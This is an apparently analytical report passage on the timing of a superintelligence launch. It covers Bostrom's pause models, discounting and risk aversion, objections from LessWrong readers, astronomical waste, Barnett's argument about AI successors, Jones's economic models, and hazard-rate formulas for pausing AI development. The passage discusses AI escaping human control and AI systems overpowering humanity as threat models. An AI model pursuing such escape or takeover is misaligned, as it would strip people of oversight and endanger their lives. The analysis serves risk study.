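About 21 percent of the people now alive would die during a wait of 9.4 years. But waiting would raise each person's chance of reaching the long life from 50 to 64 percent, and life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. The exact date matters much less than the decision to wait, since launching five years too early or too late would still give a life expectancy of more than 860 years.

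### Why slow and fast progress both shorten the wait

When progress is very slow, waiting is not worth the deaths. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls each year by 2 percent of its current level. After a year, the chance of success has risen from 50 to 51 percent, a proportional gain of 2 percent, but 2.5 percent of people have died. Launching at once would have been better, even with a 50 percent risk.

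When progress is very fast, little risk soon remains. A risk of 50 percent that falls by 90 percent a year is 5 percent after one year and 0.5 percent after two. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year. Waits of more than a decade require both a higher starting risk and fairly slow progress.

### Discounting and the quality of life

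Economists often give later benefits less weight, as Wesseler and Zilberman did when they discounted the life years lost without Golden Rice by 3 percent a year. One reason is that a person may not live to enjoy a later benefit, but Bostrom's model already accounts for that through its death rates. He adds only pure time preference, caring less about something just because it comes later. At a discount rate ρ, a year of life t years from now counts as e^(−ρt) of a year now. At 3 percent, it counts for half after 23 years and for a twentieth after 100.

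Discounting reduces the value of a long life far more than that of a short one. At 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. In the formula for the best date, adding the discount rate ρ changes m₀ + r to m₀ + ρ + r, so the wait gets longer. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait increases from 9.4 to 11.3 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and from zero to 29 years if it falls by 1 percent a year.

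Impatient people should wait longer because the risk of dying in the launch is immediate, while most of the extra life is centuries away. If life after the launch would be better as well as longer, part of the reward comes early, and impatience can shorten the best wait instead. The next table gives the best wait when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Discount rate | Life after launch equally good | Life after launch twice as good |
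|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Making the new life even better shortens the wait further, but only up to a point. Even an infinitely good life would not justify launching regardless of the risk, because people who wait may still get it. In Pascal's wager, by contrast, the infinite prize makes the believer's sacrifice irrelevant. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls 10 percent a year, people offered an infinitely good life should wait until the risk is about 34 percent, which takes 3.6 years from a starting risk of 50 percent.

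The case for very long waits is weak when it depends on discounting, because a steady rate of 3 percent a year is hard to defend for a person's own life. A 20-year-old who applied it would value her life at 70 less than a quarter as much as her life now, which most people would call imprudent.

### Risk aversion

The formula counts 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40 years. Most people's preferences are more cautious. As Bostrom points out, few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. To allow for this, he gives x years of life, after discounting and adjusting for quality, a value of

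u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ measures risk aversion. Studies of how people value length of life suggest a γ of between 0.15 and 0.35. At his middle value of 0.26, doubling a life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would accept the bet only if the chance of heads was at least 60 percent.

Risk aversion lengthens the best wait. If the discount rate is 3 percent, life is twice as good after the launch, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, risk aversion raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. People would then launch when the risk is about 21 percent instead of 25 percent.

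These values of γ are lower than the 2 and 4 that Martin and Pindyck used for losses of consumption. A γ of 2 would lengthen the same wait to about 18 years. But anyone with a γ of 1 or more would refuse even the smallest chance of immediate death, whatever the reward. People accept a small chance of death when they drive to work, so the lower values are more believable for choices about length of life.

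### A short pause at the end

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Until the dangerous system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will still work on it. Once they have it, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that stage, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

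In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5 percent a year. For the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year, and for the next year it falls by 25 percent. The rate then drops back to 5 percent a year for five years, and to 2 percent after that. The scenario also assumes the 3 percent discount rate, the better life and the middle level of risk aversion.

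If the risk is 50 percent today, it will fall to about 39 percent by the time the system is ready, 27 percent 3.6 months later and 20 percent a year after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, ending just as the rapid progress does. Five more years would lower the risk only to about 16 percent. The best pause is about nine months if today's risk is 20 percent, and a little over two years if today's risk is 80 percent.

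If people can also choose how quickly to build the system, the best plan at a starting risk of 50 percent is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. They launch five years sooner than in the original scenario, but the risk at launch is about 26 percent instead of 20. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80 percent, however, they should not hurry at all.

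The argument for pausing late is more convincing than the argument for hurrying. In the model, researchers make the same burst of progress however little they prepared for it. In practice, they might learn much less from the finished system if nobody had spent years developing ways to test it. The plan to hurry and then pause also depends on the pause taking place. If a rival made it impossible, people who had hurried would launch at a risk of 50 percent, instead of the 39 percent they would have faced after taking the full five years.

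Bostrom adds another reason to keep a late pause short. AI close to superintelligence could spread biological weapons or help to start a war, so the background death rate may rise during the pause. If that rate doubles when the system is ready, the best pause falls from about nine months to less than four when the starting risk is 20 percent, but stays at 1.3 years when the starting risk is 50 percent.

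### Letting tests set the date

The models so far fix the launch date in advance. In Bostrom's most elaborate model, people do not know how dangerous the system is, and they decide whether to launch as test results come in. When the system is ready, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. Research then lowers the risk as before. Each time the risk has fallen by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

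By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. A system with a low risk is more likely to pass, so a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. One pass is weak evidence, because a system with a 40 percent risk will pass more often than not. A series of failures is much more informative. The tests can reveal a very high risk, but they can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10 percent from one of 20 percent.

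In a scenario where the system is ready today, people who rely on the tests launch after an average of 1.4 years if its starting risk is 1 percent, and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent. Without tests, they would have to choose one launch date for every level of starting risk, and the best is 3.9 years away. Testing delays the average launch to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If later research is more productive, testing instead brings the average launch forward by about two years and slightly raises the risk.

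Testing delays the average launch in four of Bostrom's eight scenarios and brings it forward in the other four. It raises expected value in all eight, though by less than 4 percent. He attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

### Medicine without superintelligence

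When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, several readers questioned its assumption about the risk of dying without superintelligence. They argued that medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence, in which case people could wait much longer to launch it. One reader complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated how likely such medicine was.

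If the medicine cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system was ready, the best pause in the paper's five-year scenario would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a starting risk of 50 percent. At a starting risk of 80 percent, it would rise from 2.2 to 7.4 years, or to 22 years if the discount rate was 1.5 percent. Bostrom calculates that even before the medicine existed, people who were confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years could wait 50 years with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten.

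In reply to his readers, Bostrom agreed that better medicine would be a good reason to wait, but said progress had been slow. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also kill many people during a long delay. These points make it less likely that medicine will arrive in time, but they don't establish how likely that is. In his basic formula, treatments that doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years would lengthen the 9.4-year wait to about 15 years, so even a moderate chance of them should affect the best launch date.

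Other readers proposed cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, someone who died during the pause might still get the long life. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that present methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he sees formidable social obstacles.

### Outcomes worse than death

In the models, the worst outcome is death, which has a value of zero. One reader objected that AI could leave people alive in permanent servitude, perhaps because a few powerful people controlled it. Another defended the omission because Bostrom had said he would set aside outlandish possibilities. A third replied that fates worse than death happen every day, and that any technology able to cure all disease could also be used to do terrible things to people.

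That answer is persuasive, and the formula can easily include such outcomes. Suppose that a share w of failed launches leads to 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the long life would be good. This is equivalent to multiplying the starting risk by 1 + w, so it adds ln(1 + w) / r to the wait. The 9.4-year wait becomes 10.3 years if one failure in ten ends this way, and about 16 years if all of them do. The limit for launching now or never falls from 97 percent to 88 percent in the first case and to 49 percent in the second. If the misery is ten times as bad as the long life is good, the results match the second case even when only one failure in ten leads to it.

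The models may also overestimate the harm from failure. Bostrom points out that superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and suggests defining the risk as the share of people expected to die. If half of humanity survived a failed launch and lived as long as they would have after a successful one, the risk in the formula would be half the chance of failure, though this leaves out whether their lives would be good.

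### The length of the new life

Readers also called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary. He had chosen it to show that launching could raise life expectancy even at a high risk. The figure has little effect on the best launch date. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, replacing 1,400 years with an unlimited lifespan shortens the wait from 9.4 to 9.1 years.

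A much smaller benefit would change the best wait more than a larger one would. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the best wait would be about 19.5 years. Doubting that AI will cure ageing is therefore a better objection than expecting the new life to last much longer than 1,400 years.

### Postponing for ever

Running the model again a year later gives the same launch date, because the risk has fallen in the meantime. For example, a 9.4-year wait at a risk of 50 percent becomes an 8.4-year wait a year later, when the risk is 45 percent. One reader had worried that the launch would never come, because a model that gives a wait of three years today might give three years again next year if people still have 40 years left to live.

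Real people may still keep postponing a launch. They often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has resolved to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50 percent a minute to explain this hesitation. A government might likewise approve a launch in ten years' time, then postpone it whenever the date came near. Even without such inconsistency, each successive group of people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting.

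### The assumed rate of progress

The most serious weakness of the models is that nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom assumes a range of rates, and the best wait depends heavily on which one is used. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the basic formula gives a best wait of zero if the risk falls by 2 percent a year and more than nine years if it falls by 7 percent. No one can yet tell which of those rates is closer to the truth. The rate also depends on what people do during the pause. A well-funded research programme might lower the risk by 10 percent a year, while a halt that also stopped safety research might not lower it at all.

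Waiting can be better than launching at once even when no one knows how fast the risk will fall. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and is equally likely to fall by 1 percent a year or by 10. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting seven years gives about 634 if progress is slow and 901 if it is fast, an average of 767. Waiting is better because people gain about 200 years if progress is fast and lose only about 66 if it is slow. They could do better still by starting to wait, then reconsidering once they saw how quickly the research was advancing.

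Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which he meant to illustrate general patterns. He also draws no policy conclusion from the models alone. The models assume that a single person could choose the launch date, but companies and governments with different aims will all influence it. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

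## Whose losses count

Bostrom's launch dates come from models that count only people now alive. On this person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad because of its effects on particular people. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, whoever they turn out to be. People who agree about every probability and death rate can still give opposite advice about a pause if they disagree about which view is right.

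### The astronomical waste argument

In 2003 Bostrom published the astronomical waste argument. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so if our descendants will eventually settle around other stars, each year of delay wastes a year of starlight that could have supported people. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ possible lives a second.

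A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, might conclude that nothing matters more than speeding up technology. Bostrom concluded that she should care about safety instead. Delay loses a short stretch of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. Let T be the number of years the future could last, d the length of the delay, and Δ the risk reduction that the delay brings. If every year is equally valuable, the delay loses a fraction d / T of the future and saves, on average, a fraction Δ. It is therefore worthwhile, roughly, when

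Δ > d / T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". A one-year pause would have to lower the risk by only one in a billion to be worth the delay.

The number of people per star cancels out, because it affects both sides equally. The length of the future does not:

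| How long the future could last | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 years | 10 years |

If humanity faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, its expected future would be 1,000 years, and the last row would apply. The argument therefore assumes that if humanity survives the present dangers, it will be safe for a very long time. It also assumes that future lives will be worth living, that creating them is good, and that benefits count about the same whenever they arrive. Bostrom allows for some discounting, but at a steady 1 percent a year, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about one year.

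On the impersonal view, the other extinction risks that continue during a pause matter much more than the wasted starlight, which is almost negligible. Suppose nuclear war and engineered pandemics together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and the delayed technology would remove that danger. To be worthwhile, a one-year pause then has to lower the technology's own risk by about 0.01 percentage points, which is 100,000 times the threshold of one in a billion.

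### One pause, two verdicts

A hypothetical technology would prevent all deaths if it worked but has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and a one-year pause would lower that chance to 4.9 percent. If only people now alive count, the pause would save 8 million lives on average but lose up to 62 million, so it would be a bad idea. On the impersonal view, assuming a billion-year future and no other extinction risks, the reduction in risk is a million times larger than needed to justify the delay.

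Bostrom noticed in 2003 that the two views might conflict in this way. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy the distant future, extinction would take about 40 years from each of us. That would be a huge disaster, but he thought it comparable to poverty and disease, so someone with a person-affecting view would have no obvious top priority. If new technology might greatly extend present lives, they would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrived. His 2026 paper works through that second case.

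### Do living people care only about their own lives?

Several readers on LessWrong thought the 2026 paper should not have given the person-affecting view such a central place. One compared this to advising someone who wants to avoid death and does not mind killing other people. He argued that living people care about the future of humanity, and that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Another pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting healthy years leaves out both wishes.

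Bostrom answered that he does not hold the person-affecting view, all things considered. He includes it in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly representing different moral theories, and thinks it useful to work out what each theory implies. He had examined the impersonal view in earlier papers, and he considers it even further from how governments behave. Governments spend much more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and often leave debts to later generations. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

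The critic is right about that, but the effect on the launch date depends on how strongly people care about humanity's survival. We can add this concern to Bostrom's basic formula by supposing that each person values humanity's survival as much as some number of extra years of her own life. The table uses a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, and ignores other extinction risks.

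| Value of humanity's survival, in years of one's own life | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 40 | 9.6 years | 18% |
| 1,400 | 17 years | 8% |
| 14,000 | 39 years | 0.8% |

A person who values humanity's survival as much as the 40 years she has left should wait only a few months longer than a purely selfish person, because 40 years is very little compared with the 1,400 that a successful launch offers her. Someone who values humanity's survival as much as those 1,400 years should wait nearly twice as long as the selfish person.

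### Killing 97 percent

Another reader took up Bostrom's suggestion that the risk could mean the share of people expected to die. Under that interpretation, the calculation behind his 97 percent limit would also justify a technology certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the survivors 1,400 years of life each. Nearly everyone would find that horrifying. A 97 percent chance of killing everyone looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because in the first case the surviving 3 percent could rebuild.

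Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching below that risk raises life expectancy, and it leaves out fairness and people's dislike of gambling with their lives. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Such a lottery would also leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes and not only equal chances.

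The reader answered that the comparison also works against the later models. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch date leaves a risk of 32 percent. Few people would support killing 32 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries.

Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance explains some of the horror, but probably not all of it. A company that launched a product knowing it would kill a third of its users, chosen at random, could hardly defend itself by pointing to a longer average lifespan. We let patients accept high risks in surgery because they choose the operation. Most people put at risk by a launch would have no such choice, and a rise in life expectancy does not show that they would accept the risk.

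### How much risk is growth worth?

Longer life is only one of the benefits that people might lose through a delay. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones measures a person's well-being in a year with consumption c as

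u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

or as ū + ln c when γ is 1. Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. (Bostrom used a similar formula for extra years of life instead of extra consumption.)

Jones sets ū so that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption of about $40,000. If we count today's consumption as 1, today's well-being is 6. With a γ of 1, well-being keeps growing as people get richer, but more and more slowly. With a γ of 2, it can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life at most 17 percent better than it is now. With a γ of 3, the limit is 6.5, or 8 percent better.

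In his first model, running an advanced AI system raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. People should run it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. With a γ of 1, they run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, they stop after four and a half years, become 57 percent richer and accept a 4 percent chance. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never turn it on at either value of γ.

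The second model has a single risk of extinction, which people face when they adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
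| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists use higher values of γ. At those values, extra consumption loses its value faster than extra years of life do, so people have little reason to risk extinction for more consumption but can have good reason to risk it for longer lives.

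Caring more about the future can make people accept more risk in this model, which seems to contradict the astronomical waste argument. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, valuing the future almost as much as the present lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if the AI doesn't extend life. If the AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. But Jones compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it. Someone who can wait for a safer version can still give later generations longer lives, so she has no reason to accept a 91 percent risk today. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further.

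### Spending money instead of time

People can also pay for safety research without delaying anything. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent chance of death. That amount is more than annual US output per person. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of that output.

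In his model, Jones assumes a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. If only people now alive are counted, he calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of output every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averages 8.1 percent. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the 15.8 percent to 29.5 percent.

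The 15.8 percent figure seems inconsistent with valuing a life at $10 million. Spending that much comes to about $134,000 per person over ten years, but it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 per person. The March 2025 draft seems to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it counted the cost of all ten, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best level of spending on these assumptions would be zero.

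Large spending could still be worthwhile on a person-affecting view if the risk is higher. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. On that view, the first dollar spent would buy about $2 worth of safety if the risk is 5 percent. At 1 percent, counting one future generation would raise the return to about $1.20. So when the risk is small, whether to spend anything can depend on which of the two views one takes, but the choice of view matters less when the risk is several percent.

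### If AI inherits the future

The astronomical waste argument assumes that extinction would leave the universe empty. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues that this is true of an asteroid but may not be of AI, because AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity might build a civilisation of their own. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to every conscious being would then need a further reason to think the AIs' future would be less valuable than ours.

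Barnett accepts that AI systems might not be conscious, or might create great suffering. But he thinks that people who want to delay AI rarely argue for such claims, and that many of them simply prefer their own species. Many of the same people accept functionalist theories, which hold that consciousness depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. On these theories, advanced AI could well be conscious. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* claims that a long delay to make AI safer is clearly beneficial on only one of the moral perspectives it considers.

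One reply is that AI systems will probably care about different things from us, so a universe they controlled would be worse by our standards. Barnett asks whose standards those are, since people disagree about what matters. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives a better answer, which is that the kinds of beings that exist may matter more than how many there are. The commenter also sees some reason to expect that other people who reflect carefully will end up with similar values.

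Suppose an AI civilisation would have a fraction s of the value of a human one. Preventing a takeover then saves only 1 − s of the future's value, and a pause is worthwhile when

Δ × (1 − s) > d / T

In the earlier example, a one-year pause lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points. With a billion-year future, that pause is worthwhile even if s is 0.9999. The utilitarian case for delay therefore only requires AI successors to be slightly worse than us on average. But if they would be slightly better, the same reasoning is an equally strong argument against the pause.

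Another reply to Barnett is that we should delay because we are so unsure what AI systems will be worth. He answers that uncertainty is also a reason not to delay, since a delay might entrench human values worse than those AI would have had. He also warns against committing to a pause when the odds seem to favour it by only 51 to 49. As in the example of television signals that might attract visitors from space, a slightly different hunch would reverse the advice.

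However, one of the two mistakes is easier to correct than the other. People who delay can still hand power to AI later if they learn that it is conscious and has good values, but people who lose power to AI probably can't take it back. This favours waiting if research can answer those questions and the delay does not become permanent. Barnett is right that the impersonal case for delay needs a premise about AI successors, but the chance to learn is a reason for delay that does not depend on preferring our own species.

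Bostrom also maintains that people now alive would generally gain from faster AI if the risk of extinction is fairly low, perhaps below 15 percent. That is plausible when the alternative is never building it. If waiting would make the launch safer, the best choice depends on how quickly the risk falls. In his basic formula, people facing a 15 percent risk should launch at once if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, but should wait about two years if it halves every year.

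### Tiny chances of vast losses

On Bostrom's lower estimate, the supercluster could support about 10³⁰ lives over a billion years. Anyone who simply maximises expected value should therefore let a billion people die to raise the chance of that future by one in 10²⁰. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks a tiny enough chance of a vast enough good above any certain but limited good. Many people take this kind of result as proof that the reasoning is flawed somewhere.

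But fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose you are certain to receive some great good, and someone offers to multiply it by a thousand if you accept 99 percent of your current chance of getting it. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 2,000 such trades, your chance of getting anything is about 1 in 500 million. To avoid that, you have to refuse a trade that looks just as good as the one before.

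One way out is to put a ceiling on value, as Jones's formula does for consumption when γ is above 1. But with a ceiling on the total value of all lives, saving a million people here would count for almost nothing if enough people were already living well elsewhere in the universe. Another is to ignore every probability below some threshold, say one in a million. But small risks add up when people take them repeatedly, as Taleb and colleagues warn, and someone using this rule would ignore each one.

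Much of the debate about pauses does not depend on solving this problem. A pause that lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone, and people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Fanaticism is a serious objection only to someone who admits that a pause would do almost nothing to reduce the risk but defends it by appealing to the size of the future. That defence also has a practical problem, because nobody could tell a pause that lowers the risk by one in a billion from one that raises it by the same amount.

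### Old and young, sick and healthy

People alive today don't all have the same interest in a pause. We can use Bostrom's basic formula to recalculate the best wait for people with different amounts of life left. The risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Average years of life left | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 5 | none |
| 10 | 4 months |
| 40 | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 12.7 years |

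The formula assumes that a person's risk of dying stays the same every year. Most young people face very little risk for decades, so someone with 60 years left should probably wait longer than the table suggests.

Poverty and misery also make an early launch more attractive, because people with worse lives have less to lose. Jones likewise finds that people with low consumption should accept more risk for growth than rich people. Many governments and philosophers give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, an approach called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours launching sooner, since the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from speed. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

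This argument assumes that the worst-off would receive the benefits. If a treatment for ageing reached only half the people in poor countries, their expected gain would be about half as large, but a failed launch would still kill all of them. Bostrom acknowledges that the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions aside.

Prioritarians also have to decide whether an 80-year-old with five years left is worse off than a 20-year-old with 60. The 80-year-old has less time left but has already had a long life. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. On that view, the old gain little from a longer life and the young lose a great deal if a launch fails, so the best wait becomes significantly longer.

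Bostrom rejects the view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. Many old people also value the time they have left even in poor health. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that they want to go on living, but it does not show they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom expects such family ties to roughly cancel out, because young people also want their parents and grandparents to survive.

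Whoever chooses the launch date has to choose one for everybody. If an immediate launch carries a 50 percent risk of death, a healthy 20-year-old has good reason to want to wait more than a decade. But a patient with a life expectancy of five years has good reason to want the launch immediately, because about 92 percent of people with that outlook would die during a 12.7-year wait.

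## What a pause achieves and what else it changes

A healthy 20-year-old may have good reason to want a long wait before a dangerous launch, but only if the launch becomes safer in the meantime. Bostrom assumes in his models that it does. Whether it would in practice depends on what the pause stops and how people use the time.

### Standing still and moving forward

State hazard is the risk that builds up the longer people stay at a given level of technology. For example, an AI system that might escape human control could do so in any month that it runs. Step hazard is the risk of each advance to a higher level, which arises because nobody yet knows how the stronger system will behave. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues, and developers still face the risk of the remaining steps when they resume.

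Gan combines the two in a formula for the monthly rate of catastrophe:

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both hazards. During a pause, v is zero. If researchers learn nothing in that time, people live with the state hazard for longer and then still face the step hazard of all the progress they postponed.

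His numerical scenario begins when an AI system can fully automate software engineering and ends when one outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. In the scenario, safety research at its usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month.

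Gan's formulas give the following risks if a pause comes at the start of the period and developers then follow the path they would have taken anyway. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every row.

| During the pause | One-year pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers learn nothing | 76% | 76% |
| Safety research is half as productive as assumed | 57% | 41% |
| Safety research is as productive as assumed | 40% | 18% |
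| The same, and the lab moves its other research computing to safety | 15% | 3% |

A pause in which nobody learns anything slightly raises the risk, because the first system stays in use longer. The increase is small because that system has a hazard of only about 0.2 percent a month, but later systems are much more dangerous to keep running. With safety research at its usual level, waiting another month stops being worthwhile about 16 months into the period. By then the current system is very dangerous, and few steps remain that new knowledge could make safer.

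### When faster progress is safer

If most of the danger is state hazard, people may be safer hurrying through a dangerous period than lingering in it. If a stage of technology carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year and lasts 40 years, the total risk is about 18 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the total risk is about 10 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping permanently at a dangerous level of technology makes catastrophe certain eventually, however small the yearly risk. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Each year might be safer than now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

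Speed helps only if the danger eventually falls towards zero at higher levels of technology, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect this fall. As in Jones's model, people value extra consumption less as they get richer, so they become willing to give up more of it for safety. In one illustration, humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival and faces a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of risk.

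Step hazard can reverse this result. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time needed for the same progress, so the total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is zero, the total halves. If ζ is 1, as when running two experiments at once is exactly as dangerous as running them one after the other, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, perhaps because safety teams can't keep up with several new systems at once, the total doubles. A government that responds to faster progress with stricter safety measures can raise the value of ζ at which speed becomes harmful.

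In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. They add, in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can have an upper limit when hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

The argument concerns speeding up or slowing down all technology together. A pause in AI is narrower, since safety research can continue while more powerful systems wait. In an example that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use to mark the limits of their result, safety measures improve with time whatever happens to the technology:

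yearly hazard = 0.1 × (1 + t)^k / (1 + t)²

Here t is the number of years from now and k is how fast the technology grows. This report adds the 0.1, a starting hazard of 10 percent a year, for illustration. If k is 0.5, humanity has an 82 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If k is 1.5, catastrophe is eventually certain because the technology grows faster than the safety measures.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments balance safety against consumption sensibly, and accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. They expect richer societies to become safer partly through stricter regulation, so they don't oppose regulating risky technologies. Their argument is therefore a good one against halting progress in general, but much weaker against pausing a single technology while researchers make it safer, unless the pause also delays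 protection against other dangers, such as better vaccines.

### Limiting the danger and the delay

A government may want to limit the delay as well as the danger, because a long pause could let a rival country overtake it. Gan calculates how productive safety research must be, in his scenario, for a regulator to be able to promise both a maximum monthly hazard and a maximum delay.

The ceiling is about 4.9 percent a month for three leading companies together, or 1.6 percent each. With no safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the combined ceiling. At that rate, a catastrophe would occur in less than 11 days on average.

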